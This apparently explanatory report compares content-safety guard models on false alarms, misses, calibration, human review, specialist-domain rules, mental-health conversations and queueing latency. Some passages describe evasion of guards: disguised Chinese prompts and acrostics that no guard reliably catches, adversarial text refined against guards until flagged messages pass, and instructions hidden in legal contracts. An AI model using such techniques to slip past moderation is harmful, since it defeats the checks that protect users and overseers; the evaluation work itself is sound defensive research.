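### How the guards compare

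Hu left the Ethics items out of the guard comparison because content-safety guards are not meant to judge everyday morality. The next table covers the other six datasets. The general models' figures are averages of Hu's published rates for each dataset. The last column shows the error rate when half the traffic is harmful.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
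| WildGuard (7B) | 13.1% | 10.9% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20.2% | 8.7% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.5% | 7.7% | 17.6% |
| Aegis (7B) | 18.7% | 16.7% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7% | 22.7% | 19.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.8% | 34.5% | 19.7% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 3.8% | 50.2% | 27.0% |
| *Mean of six open general models* | 32.9% | 18.2% | 25.6% |

WildGuard has an advantage here because its training data overlaps with the dataset of the same name. Even if it made no errors on that dataset, its average error on the other five would be 14.4%, almost the same as Qwen2.5-32B's 14.1%. So a 7B guard at least matched a general model more than four times its size.

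*Safety-Flag* concludes that guards raise fewer false alarms than general models but often miss more harm outside the categories they were built for. All four guards have lower false-alarm rates than the general models' mean, but Llama-3.1-8B raises that mean a lot. Without Llama, the mean is about 23%, only slightly above Aegis's rate.

The evidence about categories is weaker. ShieldGemma's policy covers four types of harm, and Hu reports that it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which covers 14 types. Hu doesn't report separate miss rates for harms inside and outside each guard's categories, so the results don't show how much of ShieldGemma's 50% miss rate comes from its narrow policy and how much from failing to recognise harms that the policy covers.

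The right guard depends on how common harm is and how costly a miss is. Hu uses this formula for the average cost per message:

$$R=(1-\pi)\times\text{false-alarm rate}+\pi\times\lambda\times\text{miss rate}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of messages that are harmful, and $\lambda$ is how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. In the first section's example, with 1,000 harmful messages among 100,000 a day, Llama Guard 3 would miss 345 and raise about 4,750 false alarms. WildGuard would miss 109 and raise about 13,000. WildGuard is the better choice only if a miss is at least 35 times as bad as a false alarm, which is more plausible for a suicide threat than for swearing.

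Hu's chart applies the formula to the general models, and OLMo has the lowest cost among them when harm is rare. But at 1% harmful and $\lambda=10$, the highest $\lambda$ on the chart, OLMo's cost is 0.151 per message, compared with 0.100 for no guard at all. A miss has to count about 21 times as much as a false alarm for OLMo to be worth running on such traffic.

These differences don't show up in F1 for newer guards either. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a new processor, compares its makers' own 4B guard with Qwen3Guard-4B on 72,229 items in six languages. Their F1 scores are within a point of each other, but the makers' guard flags 9.8% of harmless items, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate.

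### Whether the confidence means anything

A guard's score is more useful if it matches how often the guard is right. The usual measure of this is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model labels 100 messages. On 60 of them its confidence is 95%, but only 45 of those labels (75%) are right, a gap of 20 points. On the other 40 its confidence is 70% and 26 labels (65%) are right, a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

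All six open general models in the main comparison were overconfident, with an average confidence of 94% and an average accuracy of 74%. ECE ranged from 0.127 for OLMo to 0.368 for Llama. ECE does not measure whether a model's errors are missed harm or false alarms, and the model that missed the most harm had nearly the best calibration.

Among the guards, ECE was 0.076 for Aegis, 0.092 for WildGuard, 0.155 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.178 for ShieldGemma. The general models had a mean ECE of 0.205, but Llama distorts this mean as well. Qwen2.5-32B's ECE averages about 0.14 over the same six datasets, better than two of the four guards.

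Temperature scaling is a cheap correction for overconfidence. The operator takes some items with known labels and finds the single number $T$ that makes the model's probabilities fit them best:

$$p_T=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}\qquad z=\ln\frac{P(\text{flag})}{P(\text{pass})}$$

For Qwen2.5-32B, Hu found a $T$ of 5.9, which turns a 99% probability of "flag" into 69%. Scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model. It cannot fix a wrong label, because a probability above 50% stays above 50%. Llama still flags 85% of safe items after scaling, but with less confidence.

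Hu fitted $T$ on data that was half harmful, unlike an office's traffic. If a model is well calibrated on that balanced data, a message it scores at 90% has only about an 8% chance of being harmful when 1% of traffic is harmful. Temperature scaling alone can't correct this, because it always leaves a score of 50% unchanged. The operator also has to subtract a constant from $z$ (about 4.6 in this case) or, better, calibrate on a sample of real messages.

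Guards need calibration too. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2025) examined nine guards and found overconfidence, especially under jailbreak attacks, though temperature scaling helped. Unfamiliar formats also hurt calibration. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.04 and 0.08 for Qwen3Guard-0.6B on four ordinary prompt sets, but 0.49 on logs of AI agents using tools.

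This guard was retrained on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a conversation or an agent log. On three unseen benchmarks, the retrained guard had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.18 with temperature scaling. Penalising overconfidence during training lowered this to 0.08. A hospital that calibrates its guard on chat messages should therefore recalibrate it before using it on agents.

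### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Confidence scores can also be used to choose which messages a person should check. Hu ranked each general model's answers by confidence, set aside the least certain for human review and measured the error rate on the rest.

| Model | No review | Least certain fifth reviewed | Least certain half reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
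| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |
| *Average* | 26% | 21% | 15% |

Reviewing the least certain half of the items cut the average error on the rest from 26% to 15%. The benefit depends on whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. The least certain fifth of the items contains 57% of Qwen2.5-32B's mistakes but only 28% of OLMo's, which is not much better than the 20% that a random fifth would contain.

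If a hospital's AI handled 100,000 messages a day, reviewing half of them at a minute each would take 833 hours, or 104 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing a fifth would take 42 people. A hospital with a tenth of that traffic would need about ten people to review half its messages. In the first section's example, staff checked only the messages the guard flagged, so the work took 96 hours a day.

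Review on this scale would also catch less harm than the table suggests. In real traffic, nearly all the uncertain messages would be safe, so reviewers would spend most of their time clearing them. They would never see harmful messages that the model confidently passed. A more realistic plan is to check flagged messages first, then use any remaining time on the least certain of the rest. Four reviewers could check about 1,900 messages a day, or 2% of the larger hospital's traffic. Hu's tables start at 20%, so they don't show how much a team this small would achieve.

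Training guards to be better calibrated might reduce the number of cases that need review. On their three unfamiliar benchmarks, Pham and colleagues found that their guard could handle 73% to 78% of cases without review. A version without the calibration training handled only 34% to 42%, although it was more accurate on the cases it handled.

An advantage of running an open model locally is that an organisation can always read its token probabilities. In Hu's tests, these were better for all six models at picking out mistakes than the confidence the model stated in words. OpenAI's service doesn't provide token probabilities for gpt-5.4-mini, so Hu could record only its stated confidence.

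### Seven guards on Chinese answers

WildGuard's 23% comes from a benchmark called C-SafeQA. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 538 risky statements and questions in Chinese and disguised them in 21 ways, such as role-play, codes and translation. Four large open models answered all of them. The researchers then asked seven guards whether each answer was unsafe. The table covers the 35,508 answers to disguised questions, except the few without a clear label.

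| Guard | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 63.5% | 12.4% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 60.2% | 14.9% | 54.8% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 45.4% | 6.8% | 52.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 43.1% | 8.1% | 49.1% |
| NemoGuard (8B) | 25.7% | 5.7% | 34.6% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 34.1% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 20.8% |

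The two Alibaba guards did best, as one might expect on Chinese text, but even the better one missed more than a third of the unsafe answers. All seven guards did badly on acrostics, where the first characters of the lines spell out the harmful message. When the AI had to write an acrostic, no guard caught more than 14% of the unsafe answers. The false-alarm rates come from safe answers to risky questions, so they don't predict how often a guard would interrupt ordinary work.

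Strangely, PolyGuard flagged safe answers more often than unsafe ones, although its 8B version had an F1 of 84% on answers in the partly Chinese TRACE benchmark. Its labels in the Safety-Flag test may have reflected the question instead of the answer. Openly harmful questions usually get a refusal, which is safe, while well-disguised ones look innocent but get a harmful answer. A guard that judged only the question would be wrong in both cases. PolyGuard also flagged at least 98% of the safe answers to three kinds of role-play prompt, which fits this explanation.

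The labels in C-SafeQA follow a strict internal policy. In one example, a user asks for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures. The policy counts a faithful translation as unsafe, so YuFeng-XGuard is marked wrong for allowing it, though many organisations would allow it too. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro proposed the labels, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the ones they disagreed on, and three experts checked samples. Yang and colleagues did not score these general models as judges, so C-SafeQA compares guards only with each other.

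### Small guards beside newer general models

Pham and colleagues compared their 0.6B guard with larger commercial models. On the agent logs, it had an F1 of 66.4%, against 66.5% for GPT-5.2 and 61.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a benchmark of written policies, it scored 64.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 81.8%. The guard handled new formats well, but it was evidently weaker at applying unfamiliar rules, where Zhang and colleagues also found a large gap.

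The most recent comparison, *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or partner. It tested how well three general models and several guards detect harms such as manipulation and encouragement of self-harm in 857 conversations. The team also trained its own guard, CompanionGuard, from Llama Guard 3. The paper reports accuracy and F1, which together determine the recall and false-alarm rate in this table.

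| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 73% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 44% | 78.3% |
| CompanionGuard (8B) | 74% | 27% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | 36% | 73.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with the researchers' policy | 46% | 19% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, with its own categories | 47% | 33% | 56.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B), with the researchers' policy | 16% | 3% | 26.4% |
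| *Flag everything* | 100% | 100% | 76.2% |

The off-the-shelf guards miss more than half of the harmful conversations. A guard of the same size trained on about 17,000 examples catches more of them than Gemini 3.8 Flash does, with fewer false alarms. GPT-5.6 Luna has the highest F1, but it flags nearly three-quarters of the safe conversations, and its F1 is barely higher than flagging every conversation would score.

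The safe conversations are unusually hard because most of them stop just before the AI's first harmful reply. Claude Sonnet 5 labeled the conversations after reading them in full with the target harm in mind. When it saw only the shortened conversations and the general policy, it agreed with its own labels 72% of the time. CompanionGuard was also trained on examples made the same way as the test. On one set of real companion chats, its F1 was 59%, still almost twice Llama Guard 3's.

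Commercial models can also disagree sharply with each other. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three of them grade 3,000 AI messages from mental-health, companion and coaching conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the AI as handling 31% of crisis messages badly, compared with 10% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini also favoured answers from its own model family.

The researchers then trained a local judge from Google's open 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, so that transcripts would never leave the building. It caught 92% of crises, which is promising for a clinic. But the target answers were the commercial models' scores, corrected using the ratings of one psychologist who had helped design the test. The result shows that a local model can learn that psychologist's standard, which other clinicians might not share.

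A local operator can sometimes close the gap without any training. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on 194 prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024. Adding a short explanation of the new term raised F1 by 0.06 on average and brought Command A and a 70-billion-parameter Llama close to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges were much less likely to apply a new definition of what counts as unsafe. A glossary of local terms is therefore likely to help a guard somewhat, but the operator should test any rule that departs from common ideas of safety.

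General models can outperform guards by a wide margin on specialist documents. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested how well models detect instructions to an AI that are hidden in legal contracts. Claude Opus 4.8 and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 had about four times the recall of the best guards, with fewer false alarms.

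## Content from medicine, finance and law: ExpGuard and GuardSet-X

A request can break a professional rule without containing any alarming words. Suppose a bank employee asks the in-house assistant for the names and phone numbers of everyone the bank refused a mortgage this year, so that a partner company can call them with an offer. If the customers never agreed to this, sharing their details probably breaks data-protection law. But many guards were trained to detect violence, abuse and sexual content, and the request contains none of these. On two benchmarks built around professional rules, general guards caught between almost none and about 90% of the harmful messages. The guard with the highest recall on data protection also flagged most of the permitted messages.

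### Harm in technical language

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EXPGUARD*, trained a 7-billion-parameter guard for finance, medicine and law. The team comes from the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank. One of their examples is a request for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so hiding it makes the holdings look safer than they are. A guard that doesn't know this meaning has little basis for recognising the request as harmful.

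To find such terms, the team collected about 766,000 page titles from Wikipedia's finance, healthcare and law categories and removed people, places and companies. GPT-4o picked out terms that could appear in a harmful request, and three people voted on which of those to keep, leaving 2,646. GPT-4o then wrote harmful requests for each term based on its Wikipedia summary, under instructions to prefer technical vocabulary to openly harmful words. It also turned Wikipedia articles into harmless questions. A small Mistral model wrote the answers, and a Gemma model wrote refusals.

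Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max then assigned every item to one of 13 kinds of harm or to "unharmful". The team kept an item only if at least two of the three models chose the same category and the result matched its intended label. This filter removes many mislabelled items, but also the ambiguous ones that a compliance department would argue about.

The test set has 2,275 items: 964 financial, 771 medical and 540 legal. Co-authors with banking experience checked the financial labels and agreed closely with the three models (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for answers). No doctor or lawyer checked the medical and legal labels. Some labels are debatable. For example, a question about arbitrage betting is labelled harmful, mainly because many betting platforms forbid the practice, although according to the explanation it is not always illegal.

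| Guard | Prompts, F1 | Harmful prompts missed | Safe prompts flagged | Answers, F1 | Harmful answers missed | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard (7B) | 93.3% | 10.5% | 2.4% | 92.7% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 84.4% | 24.7% | 3.2% | 77.4% | 37.1% | 1.1% |
| Aegis Defensive (7B) | 82.9% | 21.9% | 6.7% | 87.2% | 22.0% | 9.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 71.1% | 41.8% | 9.3% | 84.2% | 23.9% | 9.3% |
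| ShieldGemma (9B) | 17.3% | 89.6% | 0.1% | 9.3% | 94.4% | 0.0% |

WildGuard, a general guard, catches three-quarters of the specialist prompts without training aimed at medicine, finance or law. The hosted moderation services in the test did much worse, with an F1 on prompts of 14.1% for Microsoft's Azure service and 0.5% for OpenAI's. The comparison includes no frontier model, so it doesn't show whether one would beat ExpGuard.

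Retraining ExpGuard without its specialist data lowered its F1 on specialist prompts from 93.3% to 85.3%, barely above WildGuard's. F1 on answers fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%, so most of ExpGuard's 15-point lead over WildGuard there must come from something else.

Much of ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard on answers comes from the threshold. At its default setting, WildGuard flags only 1% of safe answers and catches 63% of harmful ones. When Choi and colleagues set each guard's threshold to flag 5% of safe answers, WildGuard caught 82.0% of harmful ones and ExpGuard 86.6%. At 1%, both caught 64.2%. An office that already runs WildGuard could get most of the benefit on answers by lowering its threshold. On prompts, ExpGuard still has a clear lead at the 5% setting, catching 91.3% of harmful prompts against WildGuard's 78.2%.

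ShieldGemma's results change even more. It misses nine in ten harmful prompts at its default threshold, but catches 54.8% when the threshold is set to allow 5% false alarms. The model evidently scores many of the missed prompts higher than most safe ones, but still below the default threshold.

ExpGuard still performs about as well as WildGuard on general content. Its average F1 on public benchmarks is 85.7% for prompts and 78.5% for answers, compared with WildGuard's 84.2% and 78.8%.

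The low false-alarm rates on specialist prompts are harder to trust. ExpGuard flags 2.4% of safe prompts in its own test but 14.8% on average in the public sets. For the organisation in the first section, those rates would mean about 2,400 and 14,700 false alarms a day. The safe specialist prompts are mostly educational questions, while the harmful ones ask how to carry something out, so a guard could learn to tell them apart by their style. A harder test would include legitimate requests for practical detail, such as a bank's fraud investigator asking exactly how a laundering scheme works.

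Unsafe medical advice is the weakest area. ExpGuard misses 20.1% of harmful medical answers and WildGuard misses 54.3%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, ExpGuard catches only 42.7% of them and WildGuard 47.7%.

### Rules taken from real policies

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *GUARDSET-X* from written rules instead of vocabulary. They gathered more than 150 policy documents, including guidance from bar associations and financial regulators, company codes of conduct, the EU AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. GPT-4o helped turn these into more than 1,000 specific rules. The team used language models with weak or no safety training to write messages that break each rule, then had each message rewritten into a permitted one on the same topic. The dataset has over 100,000 items in eight domains (finance, law, human resources, education, social media, cybersecurity, code generation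 and general regulation), but doesn't cover medicine.

The team also released this benchmark under the name PolyGuard. It has no connection with the PolyGuard guard models in earlier sections.

Kang and colleagues ran 19 guards in their default configurations, so the guards applied their makers' categories and were not given the rules that the messages broke. In the table, "data protection" means the items based on the GDPR.

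| Guard | Data protection, recall | F1 | Finance, recall | F1 | Law, recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 3.4% | 6.0% | 60.6% | 58.5% | 65.8% | 56.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 4.6% | 7.2% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 24.5% | 32.7% | 49.0% | 49.6% | 49.2% | 44.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | 60.2% | 64.4% | 82.8% | 64.6% | 86.6% | 62.2% |
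| LLM Guard (GPT-4o) | 74.0% | 74.5% | 75.6% | 85.9% | 55.7% | 71.0% |
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 80.0% | 80.3% | 74.3% | 85.0% | 50.7% | 66.8% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 84.9% | 81.7% | 62.8% | 76.9% | 49.7% | 65.6% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 87.8% | 78.2% | 86.0% | 90.4% | 74.3% | 80.2% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 90.2% | 66.4% | 77.1% | 86.5% | 63.8% | 76.4% |
| *Flag everything* | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 66.7% |

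LLM Guard passes the text to GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model from 2024, so an organisation could not run this version on its own machines. IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian has a higher F1 than LLM Guard in all three columns. That is a good result for local guards, although GPT-4o is well behind the models of late 2026.

A guard can't be expected to flag content outside its categories. Azure's service looks for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, so its near-zero recall on data protection doesn't show much about how well it detects those four. Llama Guard 4 is a less clear case because Meta's list does include privacy. But the list defines privacy violations as text that exposes sensitive personal information, and the mortgage request at the start of this section exposes nothing yet, so the guard could allow it and still be following its instructions. Scope can't be the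 whole explanation, though, because Llama Guard 2 and 3 also have a privacy category and catch far more.

High recall has a cost that the table partly hides. Because half the items are safe, recall and F1 together give a rough false-alarm rate:

$$\text{false-alarm rate}\approx\frac{2\times\text{recall}}{F_1}-\text{recall}-1$$

These estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over many categories. On data protection, WildGuard flags about 80% of the permitted messages and 90% of the forbidden ones, so its F1 is no better than if it flagged everything. Granite Guardian 5B and MD-Judge 2 flag about 20% of the permitted messages and are much more useful. In finance, however, WildGuard raises almost no false alarms, so an operator can't assume that a guard's false-alarm rate on one kind of professional content will hold for another.

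Llama Guard 2 errs in the opposite direction, flagging roughly three-quarters of the permitted finance messages. In law, it flags permitted messages at least as often as forbidden ones. A likely cause is the "specialized advice" category, which Meta added in that version to cover financial, medical and legal advice. The first Llama Guard had no such category and raised almost no false alarms in finance, though it also caught only 13.5% of the harmful messages. Specialised advice is ordinary work for a bank or a law firm. The operator can delete this category from the list in the request and test again.

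Kang and colleagues conclude that guards tend to miss harm rather than raise false alarms. This is true on average, but some guards raise many false alarms. On the Instagram rules, for which the paper reports false-alarm rates, Azure's service flags 3% of permitted messages, WildGuard 38% and Granite Guardian 3B 53%.

The claim that small guards can beat larger ones should also be treated with caution. Llama Guard 3's 1B version has a higher average F1 than the 8B version (48.5% against 42.3%). But its recall is between 44% and 53% in every domain, and it flags 44% of the permitted Instagram messages, which is about what random guessing would achieve. The comparison between the two Granite models is sounder, and the smaller one beats the larger in finance and law.

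The benchmark also tests deliberate evasion. The researchers took messages that five of the better guards had all flagged and added text designed to change the verdict, refining that text using the guards' responses. In finance, this got 84% of the messages past Granite Guardian 5B, 33% past LLM Guard and 4% past WildGuard. So the choice of guard also depends on whether the main worry is careless staff or someone trying to get around the check.

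### Conversations about suicide and self-harm

Mental-health chats pose a different problem, because distress is what people come to talk about. The digital health company Sword Health argues that treating every emotional statement as a safety issue causes unnecessary escalation and makes people less willing to open up. Its researchers built a guard that uses a clinical definition of "safe", so that ordinary talk of sadness or anger passes. The guard, described in *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026), comes in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Licensed clinical psychologists labelled the test conversations turn by turn. According to the model card, *MindGuard 4B*, the 1,134 labelled turns come from only 67 conversations, all in English. It also includes a warning against using the guard on single messages.

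The best figures for a small clinical classifier come from a related system by an overlapping team. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) use a lightweight classifier that reads the user's latest message with all earlier turns and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others. They tested it on human-written prompts from NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 set, with and without a second check, and report the results in their supplement. The classifier alone caught 88.8% of the risky prompts and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the safe ones. With the second check, it caught 87.7% and wrongly flagged 1.6%.

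For 10,000 safe messages, that would cut false alarms from 1,000 to 160, but it would also miss about one more in every hundred risky messages. On Reddit posts about mental health, the full system caught 88% of the risky posts and wrongly flagged 6% of the safe ones. Both test sets consist of single messages, but the system is meant for conversations in which risk can build up over many turns.

Studies that compare AI judges with clinicians often use models that a clinic can't run on its own hardware. The four judges in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), for example, were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The local judge that Keeman and Keeman trained from Gemma 4, described in the previous section, is one of the few exceptions.

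### Adapting a guard to one sector

The best measurements are for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on the organisation's own kind of content. ExpGuard took about three hours to train on four H200 data-centre GPUs, and its data and code are public. A 1.5-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 89.6% on specialist prompts, compared with WildGuard's 84.4%. It scored only 77.9% on public prompt sets, so an office that chose it should probably run a general guard as well. Adding 270 specialist jailbreaks to the training data put ExpGuard well ahead of the other guards against such attacks.

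These results may not carry over to real messages, because ExpGuard's test items came from the same process as its training data. A guard's scores can drop on a different kind of test. For example, ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports that a small guard from the Canadian research institute Mila had an F1 of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples, but a recall of about 0.89 on a smaller set of indirect and coded messages written by people. Its makers have not yet confirmed that it works on real output.

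Fine-tuning can also fail badly on rare cases. In *MHDash* (2026), a test on mental-health dialogues, the fine-tuned classifiers did well on common types of message but missed every case of suicidal behaviour. Even the best general model missed 56%. A clinic that trains a guard on its own records will have few examples of the worst emergencies, so overall accuracy would hardly change if the guard missed them all.

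Writing a policy for a guard that accepts one requires much less data, but earlier sections showed that such guards struggle with exceptions. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a simple rule can go wrong. The researchers worked with two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology to define four rules for a chatbot's replies. One rule is that a reply to someone in crisis must include a recognised source of help, such as the US crisis line 988. The researchers then had Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model that needs about 84 GB at the 8 bits per parameter they used, apply the rules to 294 conversations.

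In 55 of the 65 conversations where the reply already contained a crisis resource, the judge's verdict still required one to be added. When the researchers asked the same model only whether the reply contained a recognised resource, it answered correctly in 54 of those 55 cases, so it could detect the resource but didn't take it into account when applying the rule.

Lyu and colleagues therefore have the model answer a list of factual questions about the conversation, while a text search looks for the emergency numbers and ordinary code applies the rules to the answers. Each verdict is easy to trace, and the design fits the earlier finding that guards do better when they check one rule at a time. But the new system raised false crisis alarms in 48.1% of cases, compared with 28.4% for the judge. It assumes the more dangerous possibility whenever a fact is unclear, and the two trainees chose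 to keep that rule after seeing the false alarms.

Small wording changes also affected the results. After the team revised the rules and the factual questions, the system blocked 16.0% of replies to 500 borderline health prompts, up from 6.0%. Most of a panel of guards had judged these prompts harmless. The changed rules accounted for a net 6 of the 50 extra blocks, and the reworded questions for the rest. An organisation should rerun its tests after every policy edit, even one that looks cosmetic.

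Whichever route it takes, the organisation needs its own test messages. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes how the operator of Ash, an AI therapist, used a judge model and psychologists to check its suicide-risk detector on 20,000 real conversations. The judge independently assesses each transcript, whether or not the detector flagged it, so the check can find misses as well as false alarms. Smaller organisations could begin with public examples. SonderMind (2026), a mental-health company, has released data for calibrating guardrails, which it describes as a starting point and not proof of safety. For a bank or law firm, the paired design of GuardSet-X is worth copying. For every message that breaks a rule, staff would write a similar one that doesn't.

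At least two people should label each message, because experts disagree. In *K-Bench* (2026), pairs of clinicians agreed on the severity of risk 75.3% of the time, while an AI judge matched the clinicians' consensus 82.5% of the time. The higher figure doesn't show that the judge is better than a clinician, because a consensus is easier to match than one colleague's opinion. The two trainees in Lyu and colleagues' study chose the same severity for only 59 of 94 messages. If an organisation's own reviewers disagree that often, it should settle what the rule means before attributing errors to the guard.

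## Running a guard at busy times: response times and queues

A guard that labels a message in 50 milliseconds in a benchmark can take half a second or more in use, because messages arrive unevenly and have to queue. The wait depends mainly on how close the traffic is to the maximum rate the hardware can handle.

Published response times usually leave out the time a message spends waiting in a queue. Artificial Analysis timed guards on B200-class GPUs, which are fast NVIDIA chips for data centres. It sent each guard 20 warm-up requests, discarded those times, and then timed 450 prompts from three public sets, one at a time. This measures service time, which is how long the hardware takes to process a message when it is otherwise idle. It is a fair way to compare guards, but it doesn't show how long the same guard would take on a clinic's slower card when six people send messages at once.

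Even service times for the same guard vary with the test. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports 744 ms per request for WildGuard on an A100, an older data-centre GPU. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) reports a median of 22 ms on the newer H100. A better chip can't explain a difference of more than 30-fold. Avinash and colleagues, who work for the guardrail vendor FutureAGI, stopped every guard after two tokens. WildGuard normally gives three separate judgments, so the 22 ms figure probably doesn't cover a complete answer.

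### One guard and one queue

Suppose a guard checks one message at a time and averages 20 a second, or 50 ms each. This is almost exactly the speed that Minko and colleagues measured on the A100 for the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard. If messages arrive at random, at an average of $\lambda$ per second, and the time per check also varies at random (following an exponential distribution), queueing theory gives two simple formulas:

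$$\text{mean time}=\frac{1}{20-\lambda}\text{ seconds}\qquad\text{share slower than }t\text{ seconds}=e^{-(20-\lambda)t}$$

Both response times include the wait and the check itself. At 18 messages a second, the guard is busy 90% of the time, and an average of nine messages are ahead of each new one. At 50 ms per check, those nine checks and the new message's own take an average of 500 ms.

| Messages per second | Guard busy | Average number ahead | Mean time | 99th percentile | Slower than one second |
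|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0.3 | 67 ms | 307 ms | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 50% | 1 | 100 ms | 461 ms | under 0.01% |
| 15 | 75% | 3 | 200 ms | 921 ms | 0.7% |
| 18 | 90% | 9 | 500 ms | 2.3 s | 13.5% |
| 19 | 95% | 19 | 1 s | 4.6 s | 37% |

Going from 10 messages a second to 18 makes the mean response time five times as long, and going from 18 to 19 doubles it. Above 20 a second, the formulas no longer apply because the queue keeps growing. If 25 messages a second arrive for one minute, 300 are left waiting, and the last one waits 15 seconds. Even if traffic then drops to 10 a second, the guard takes another 30 seconds to clear the queue.

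This guard would be fast enough for the organisation in the first section. If its 100,000 daily messages all arrive within eight working hours, the average rate is 3.5 a second and the mean response time is 61 ms. At a peak of three times that rate, the mean response time would be about 100 ms.

Slower guards build up long queues at much lower message rates. *RealGuard* reports 792 ms per check for the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, and 57 ms for its own guard of the same size, which reasons in its internal states instead. Checking one message at a time, GuardReasoner can handle about 1.3 messages a second and RealGuard about 17.6. With one message arriving per second, the formula gives mean response times of 3.8 seconds and 60 ms, so queueing widens the difference from 14-fold to 63-fold. At 3.5 messages a second, GuardReasoner's queue would keep growing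 unless it processed several messages at once.

Splitting a policy into separate questions also uses up capacity. Asking about 29 rules one at a time helped gpt-oss-safeguard a lot in the SafePyramid test, but at 3.5 messages a second it would require about 100 checks a second.

Operators usually set a latency budget for a high percentile of checks, because the mean doesn't show how long the slowest checks take. At 10 messages a second, the mean in the table is only 100 ms, but one check in 100 takes longer than 461 ms. A conversation of 20 exchanges, with a check on each prompt and each answer, has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one check that slow.

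Some checks are slow even without a queue. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small classifier running on a Tesla T4, an older and cheaper GPU that a small site might own. Its median time was 41 ms, but its 99th percentile was 326 ms. An operator who planned around the median would greatly underestimate how long the slowest checks take.

### Processing several messages at once

The queue above is too pessimistic because it leaves out batching. A GPU working on one short text leaves much of its computing power idle, so serving software processes several messages together in a batch.

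Batching can greatly increase the number of messages a guard checks per second. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) ran a classifier built on an 8-billion-parameter model on a Huawei Ascend 910C, a data-centre AI chip. Handling one message at a time, it took 46 ms per message, or 22 messages a second. In batches of 64, it handled 151 a second, or one every 6.6 ms on average. Batching therefore increased capacity sevenfold, but all 64 messages in a batch finished together after about 425 ms, so each took about nine times as long as it would have alone.

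Minko and colleagues found the same trade-off with GLiNER Guard, an encoder with 147 million parameters. Processing one request at a time on an A100, it took 20 ms per request and handled 51 requests a second. Under heavy traffic, with batches of up to 64, it handled 194 requests a second, but the median response time was 480 ms and the 99th percentile was 900 ms.

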